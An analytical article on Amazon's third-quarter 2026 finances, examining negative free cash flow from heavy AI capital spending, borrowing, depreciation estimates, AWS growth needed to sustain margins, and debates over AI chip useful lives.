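Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion of cash in the third quarter of 2026, 19% more than a year earlier, according to 海豚研究. The company paid $77.3 billion for property and equipment, or $75.9 billion after sale proceeds and incentives. Free cash flow was therefore minus $33.5 billion, while operating income was $28.1 billion.

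The table shows the same change over twelve-month periods, in billions of dollars. The cash flows come from Amazon, and net purchases are the difference between them. For 2025, however, net purchases are the $128 billion that D'Innocenzio reports, and cash from operations is calculated.

| Twelve months to | Cash from operations | Net purchases of property and equipment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
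| September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 |
| December 2025 | about 139 | about 128 | 11.2 |
| March 2026 | 148.5 | 147.3 | 1.2 |
| June 2026 | 161.4 | 169.0 | −7.6 |
| September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

Cash from operations grew by 29% over the year, so the existing business is not short of money. Purchases grew by 82%.

### Spending plans and memory prices

Net purchases were $43.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $53.1 billion in the second, then rose 43% in the third. Olsavsky told analysts that the third-quarter spending was mainly for AWS and AI, according to *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街* (陆, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news service 第一财经.

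Amazon planned in February to spend $200 billion in 2026, raised the plan to $220 billion in July and kept that figure in October. That leaves only about $48 billion for the fourth quarter. 海豚研究 notes that analysts had expected about $65 billion and concludes that third-quarter spending was unusually high. Management did not directly explain the jump, which 海豚研究 suspects came from higher prices for memory chips and other hardware, along with the timing of payments.

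The two causes would affect profit differently. If Amazon only paid some bills earlier, its depreciation would stay the same. If memory cost more, Amazon got less computing for its money, and the extra cost will raise depreciation for as long as it uses the servers. For example, if memory makes up a fifth of a server's cost and its price doubles, the server's cost and quarterly depreciation both rise by 20%.

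AWS can pass the higher cost of memory on to customers while computing is scarce, and it has raised some prices. But if memory becomes cheap again in 2028, a competitor that buys then can charge less, while AWS is still depreciating the memory it bought at 2026 prices.

Olsavsky said spending would rise significantly in 2027 but gave no amount. Before the results, investors expected spending of $325 billion to $350 billion, according to 海豚研究, compared with about $247 billion of cash from operations. 海豚研究 estimates a shortfall of $80 billion to $100 billion, or 70% to 90% of the $114.2 billion in cash and marketable securities that Amazon held at the end of September.

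Amazon is borrowing to cover the gap. It took on $53.4 billion of new long-term debt in the first quarter of 2026, $13.6 billion in the second and $48.1 billion in the third, a total of $115.1 billion. Its long-term debt is now about $173.1 billion. Jassy said on the October call that Amazon can afford the plan and that AI is a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity, according to 华尔街见闻.

The operating margin excludes interest on this debt. At 5% interest, the new borrowing would cost about $1.4 billion a quarter, or 0.7% of third-quarter sales. Free cash flow excludes purchases of shares in other companies. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more, according to Herrera, so its total need for cash is larger than the table shows.

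Herrera reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. Amazon plans to spend a little under a third of that.

### How much depreciation the record quarter included

Amazon's depreciation was $41.9 billion in 2025, up 31% from 2024, according to company filing data in PortfolioSavvy's *Depreciation of AMAZON COM INC*. Fourth-quarter depreciation was $12.1 billion, up 37%. The first three quarters totaled $29.7 billion, so if depreciation rose steadily through the year, it was about $10.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

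(The depreciation line in Amazon's cash-flow statement is larger because it also includes such things as the cost of films and leases.)

Past spending suggests that Amazon's depreciation was roughly $15.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025, quarterly depreciation rose by about $3.3 billion. Amazon had bought $115.9 billion of property and equipment in the twelve months to September 2025, so each dollar of purchases added about 2.8 cents to quarterly depreciation by the following quarter, net of old equipment that had reached the end of its life. Amazon bought another $134.8 billion between October 2025 and June 2026. At the same rate, these purchases would have added $3.8 billion to quarterly depreciation since the fourth quarter of 2025.

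The true figure could easily be a billion dollars higher or lower, because the rate depends on how much of the money went into chips and how quickly Amazon installed them. But a $5.1 billion increase over the year is consistent with the $5.8 billion rise in technology and infrastructure expense, which includes most data-centre depreciation.

By these estimates, depreciation rose from 6.0% of sales to 7.9%. If it had grown only as fast as sales, the operating margin would have been almost 2 percentage points higher. This is an important argument against the view that Amazon set the record by keeping AI costs out of its accounts, because the accounts already included costs of roughly this size and the rest of the business more than made up for them.

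Many more depreciation charges are on the way. Amazon's net purchases were 3.1 times its depreciation in 2025 and about 4.8 times in the third quarter of 2026. The two amounts would eventually be about equal at a company that only replaced what wore out.

Part of the gap is construction in progress, the accounting term for assets that Amazon has paid for but not yet started using. It rose from $46.6 billion at the end of 2024 to $71.7 billion at the end of 2025, an increase equal to a fifth of the year's capital expenditure. If the same proportion of the $172.2 billion spent in the first nine months of 2026 was still not in use in September, the total had reached about $105 billion.

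Putting all of that into service would add $1.1 billion to quarterly depreciation if it were all buildings and other assets that last 25 years, or $3.6 billion with the mix of chips and buildings in the next example. With no new sales, the added depreciation would have reduced the record margin to between 12.1% and 13.4%. The $1.1 billion figure is probably closer, because AWS fills its buildings with chips soon after they are ready. Jassy said that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which comes to roughly 570,000 a quarter.

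### What one quarter's purchases will cost

The eventual quarterly depreciation on the third quarter's $75.9 billion of net purchases depends on how much went into chips and how long they last. The table shows this depreciation in billions of dollars, assuming that Amazon depreciates everything except servers and networking equipment over 25 years, that all the purchases enter service and that none have any resale value.

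| Share spent on servers and networking | Four-year life | Five-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 70% | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

In the middle case, Amazon spent $45.5 billion on servers and networking equipment, which adds $2.3 billion a quarter in depreciation over five years. The other $30.4 billion adds $0.3 billion a quarter. Because this equipment makes up 60% of the spending and nearly 90% of the early depreciation, the dispute over its useful life matters far more than any over buildings.

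Each extra $1 billion of quarterly depreciation lowers Amazon's operating margin by 0.5 percentage points at third-quarter sales, and AWS's by 2.2 points if AWS bears all of it. In the middle case, depreciation on a single quarter's purchases would lower Amazon's margin by 1.3 points and AWS's by up to 5.6 points. These estimates assume that the new equipment brings in no additional sales.

### How fast AWS has to grow

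AWS can keep its margin only if its sales grow as fast as its depreciation, or if its other costs fall as a share of sales. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* notes that Amazon's filings give AWS's own depreciation for only some quarters. If AWS bore $10 billion of the estimated $15.9 billion of depreciation in the record quarter, it earned $27.8 billion before depreciation, or 60.4% of its sales.

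The increase in quarterly depreciation by the third quarter of 2027 depends on purchases made between July 2026 and June 2027. These would total about $292 billion if Amazon's 2027 spending is in the middle of the range investors expected and is spread evenly over the year. At 2.8 cents per dollar of purchases, quarterly depreciation would rise by $8.2 billion. With 85% of that increase in AWS, the segment's quarterly depreciation would go from $10 billion to $17 billion.

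The next table shows what happens at different rates of AWS growth. It assumes that AWS still earns 60.4% of sales before depreciation, and that the retail segments keep their 6.6% margin and grow 9%, about the rate 海豚研究 calculates from the midpoint of Amazon's fourth-quarter forecast.

| AWS sales growth to Q3 2027 | AWS operating income, $ billion | AWS margin | Amazon's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
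| 20% | 16.3 | 29.6% | 12.2% |
| 30% | 19.1 | 32.0% | 13.2% |
| 40% | 21.9 | 34.0% | 14.1% |
| 50% | 24.7 | 35.8% | 15.0% |

AWS would need to grow by about 25% to earn the same operating income as in the record quarter, and by 70% to keep its margin. Growth of about 38% at AWS would be enough to hold Amazon's overall margin at 13.9%, because AWS would make up a larger share of sales even as its own margin fell. Management forecasts growth of more than 40% in 2027, so on these assumptions Amazon could sustain the record margin, but only narrowly.

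The result depends on the guess that AWS's current depreciation was $10 billion. If it was $8 billion, AWS would have to grow by about 42% to hold Amazon's margin. If it was $12 billion, growth of 35% would be enough.

AWS may also do better than the table suggests. Over the past year, its depreciation probably grew considerably faster than its sales, which rose 39%, yet its margin held up, so its other costs must have fallen as a share of sales. This makes sense for AI, because customers pay mainly to use expensive machines and need fewer AWS staff per dollar they spend. If earnings before depreciation rose from 60.4% to 63.4% of sales, 40% growth would give AWS a margin of 37% and Amazon 15%.

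海豚研究 is more optimistic still. It values AWS assuming that the segment's profit will grow by about 44% in 2027, which would require roughly the current margin or a slightly higher one. In the table, profit grows by only 23% when sales grow 40%. AWS would have to make up the difference through cheaper chips, higher prices or fuller data centres.

Depreciation and sales will not rise smoothly together. Management expects a lot of capacity to come into use over the next eight to ten quarters, and a large site that opens late in a quarter may bring depreciation before it has many paying customers. In October 2025, management warned that depreciation from AI spending would keep AWS's margin fluctuating, according to VectorShift, a site that summarises earnings calls. In April 2026, management also said that capital expenditure was growing faster than revenue for the time being, according to MarketBeat.

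### How long an AI chip lasts

All these estimates rely on useful lives that Amazon chooses within accounting rules. A longer life lowers quarterly depreciation and raises operating income without changing Amazon's cash spending.

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, made the best-known version of the sceptics' case in November 2025. He argued that the big cloud companies had been lengthening the lives they assume for computing equipment, while new generations of Nvidia chips arrive every two or three years. He estimated that this would understate the industry's depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The newsletter Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?* takes a similar view of the chips, calling GPUs "perishable" rather than long-lasting capital assets.

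Amazon fits only part of this description. In 2024 it lengthened the estimated life of its servers from five years to six. But on 1 January 2025, ten months before Burry's argument, it cut the estimate back to five years for some servers and networking equipment, citing the faster pace of technology development, particularly in AI. The change added $1.4 billion to its depreciation in 2025.

Spreading a new server's cost over five years instead of six raises the yearly charge by a thirtieth of the cost, and by more if the server is already partly depreciated. The $1.4 billion increase therefore means the change covered at most about $42 billion of equipment. Amazon's servers and networking equipment had cost $113.2 billion at the start of 2025 and $172.5 billion at the end, so most of it probably kept the six-year life. That is reasonable for ordinary servers but harder to defend for any AI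 chips that also kept it.

A change in depreciation rules does not appear to have contributed to the record margin. Hudson Labs, using filings up to the first quarter of 2026, dates Amazon's latest change to January 2025. Unless Amazon made another change after March 2026, the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 both use the shorter useful life.

The sceptics could still be right that the margin is overstated. If Amazon had $100 billion of AI equipment in service in the record quarter, measured at cost and depreciated over five years, a four-year life would have added $1.25 billion to depreciation and reduced the margin to 13.3%. A three-year life, closer to what Burry has in mind, would have added $3.3 billion and reduced the margin to 12.3%. Using a shorter life would also lower last year's margin, though by less, because Amazon owned less AI equipment then.

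Customers are still paying well for older chips, and prices for H200 servers and the previous generation of Trainium rose this year. This is the best argument against the claim that chips lose most of their value after two or three years, because if that were true, the prices of older chips should already be falling.

But these are prices during a shortage. A chip that Amazon installed in September 2026 has to earn money until 2031 to justify a five-year life, and nobody knows what it will rent for by then. It may still work well, and AWS could move it to less demanding jobs, but it would take up electricity and space that a newer chip could use to do more work. If power is scarce, it can make sense to remove a chip long before it breaks.

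Long contracts protect AWS for part of that time. According to Herrera, Anthropic must pay its ten-year minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. That makes the revenue safer, provided Anthropic can pay, but if the chips last five years, AWS would have to buy a second set before the contract ends.

A five-year life looks defensible for now. The strongest reason to doubt it is that the evidence comes from a period when customers will take almost any working chip. If Amazon shortened the life again, the extra depreciation would reduce operating income immediately, as it did in 2025. If five years proved too long, Amazon would bear the cost later through write-downs or early retirements.

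### Whether the spending earns enough

Management argues that demand already exists. Jassy said customers were "gobbling" up chips almost as fast as Amazon installed them, and management expects strong returns on its investment. 海豚研究 complains that Amazon has not quantified those returns or its 2027 spending, and that management avoided a direct answer when analysts asked.

A crude estimate from published figures is that AWS's extra earnings would repay a year of its spending on property and equipment in about 4.6 years, before tax and interest. AWS's annualized sales rose by about $52 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. If AWS earns 60.4% on those added sales before depreciation, it makes an extra $31 billion a year. Amazon bought $169 billion of property and equipment in the twelve months to June 2026. At 85% of the total, AWS's share was $144 billion.

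A payback of 4.6 years would be acceptable if chips last five years and buildings much longer, but poor if the chips last only three. The estimate could be too long because some of the equipment had not yet brought in any sales, or too short because part of the increase came from AWS selling more of its older capacity and raising some prices. At a 50% margin before depreciation, the payback lengthens to 5.5 years.

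Investors' doubts are reasonable even though AWS is growing quickly. 海豚研究 criticizes the cash outflow but still forecasts that Amazon's operating income will rise from $104.4 billion in the twelve months to September 2026 to about $154 billion in 2027 and $210 billion in 2028. It expects the spending to hurt the share price through borrowing and uncertainty well before it hurts operating profit.

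### The fourth-quarter forecast

Amazon's fourth-quarter forecast implies an operating margin of 11.9% at the low end ($28.5 billion of operating income on $240 billion of sales) and 13.6% at the high end ($33.5 billion on $247 billion), both below the third quarter's record 13.9%.

However, Amazon tends to forecast low. Without one-time items, its operating income beat the top of its forecast range in each of the last five quarters. The table compares the two in billions of dollars. The forecast for the fourth quarter of 2025 comes from Game Industry Library, and the adjustments are the special charges and one-time gains already described.

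| Quarter | Top of forecast | Reported operating income | Without known one-time items | Amount above the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 20.5 | 17.4 | 21.7 | 1.2 |
| Q4 2025 | 26.0 | 25.0 | 27.4 | 1.4 |
| Q1 2026 | 21.5 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 2.4 |
| Q2 2026 | 24.0 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 2.3 |
| Q3 2026 | 26.5 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 1.6 |

Amazon's reported figures stayed within its forecast range in both quarters of 2025, so the forecasts do not protect investors from lawsuits, severance or write-downs.

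If Amazon beat the top of its new forecast by a similar amount, it would earn $34.7 billion to $35.9 billion. On the highest sales in its forecast, that would be another record margin, at 14.0% to 14.5%. 海豚研究 expects about $34.5 billion and says the more optimistic investors wanted a forecast of $34 billion to $35 billion.

Even a new record margin in the fourth quarter would be little evidence about depreciation, because holiday sales temporarily shrink fixed costs as a share of sales. The third quarter's purchases should raise depreciation to about $18 billion, but that is only 7.4% of $243.5 billion in sales, down from an estimated 7.9% in the third quarter. The first quarter of 2027 will be a harder test. If sales are 15% higher than a year earlier, depreciation will be about 9.3% of sales, up from 7.3% in the first quarter of 2026. To match that quarter's 13.1% margin, Amazon will have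 to make up the 2 percentage points through savings elsewhere or a more profitable mix of sales.
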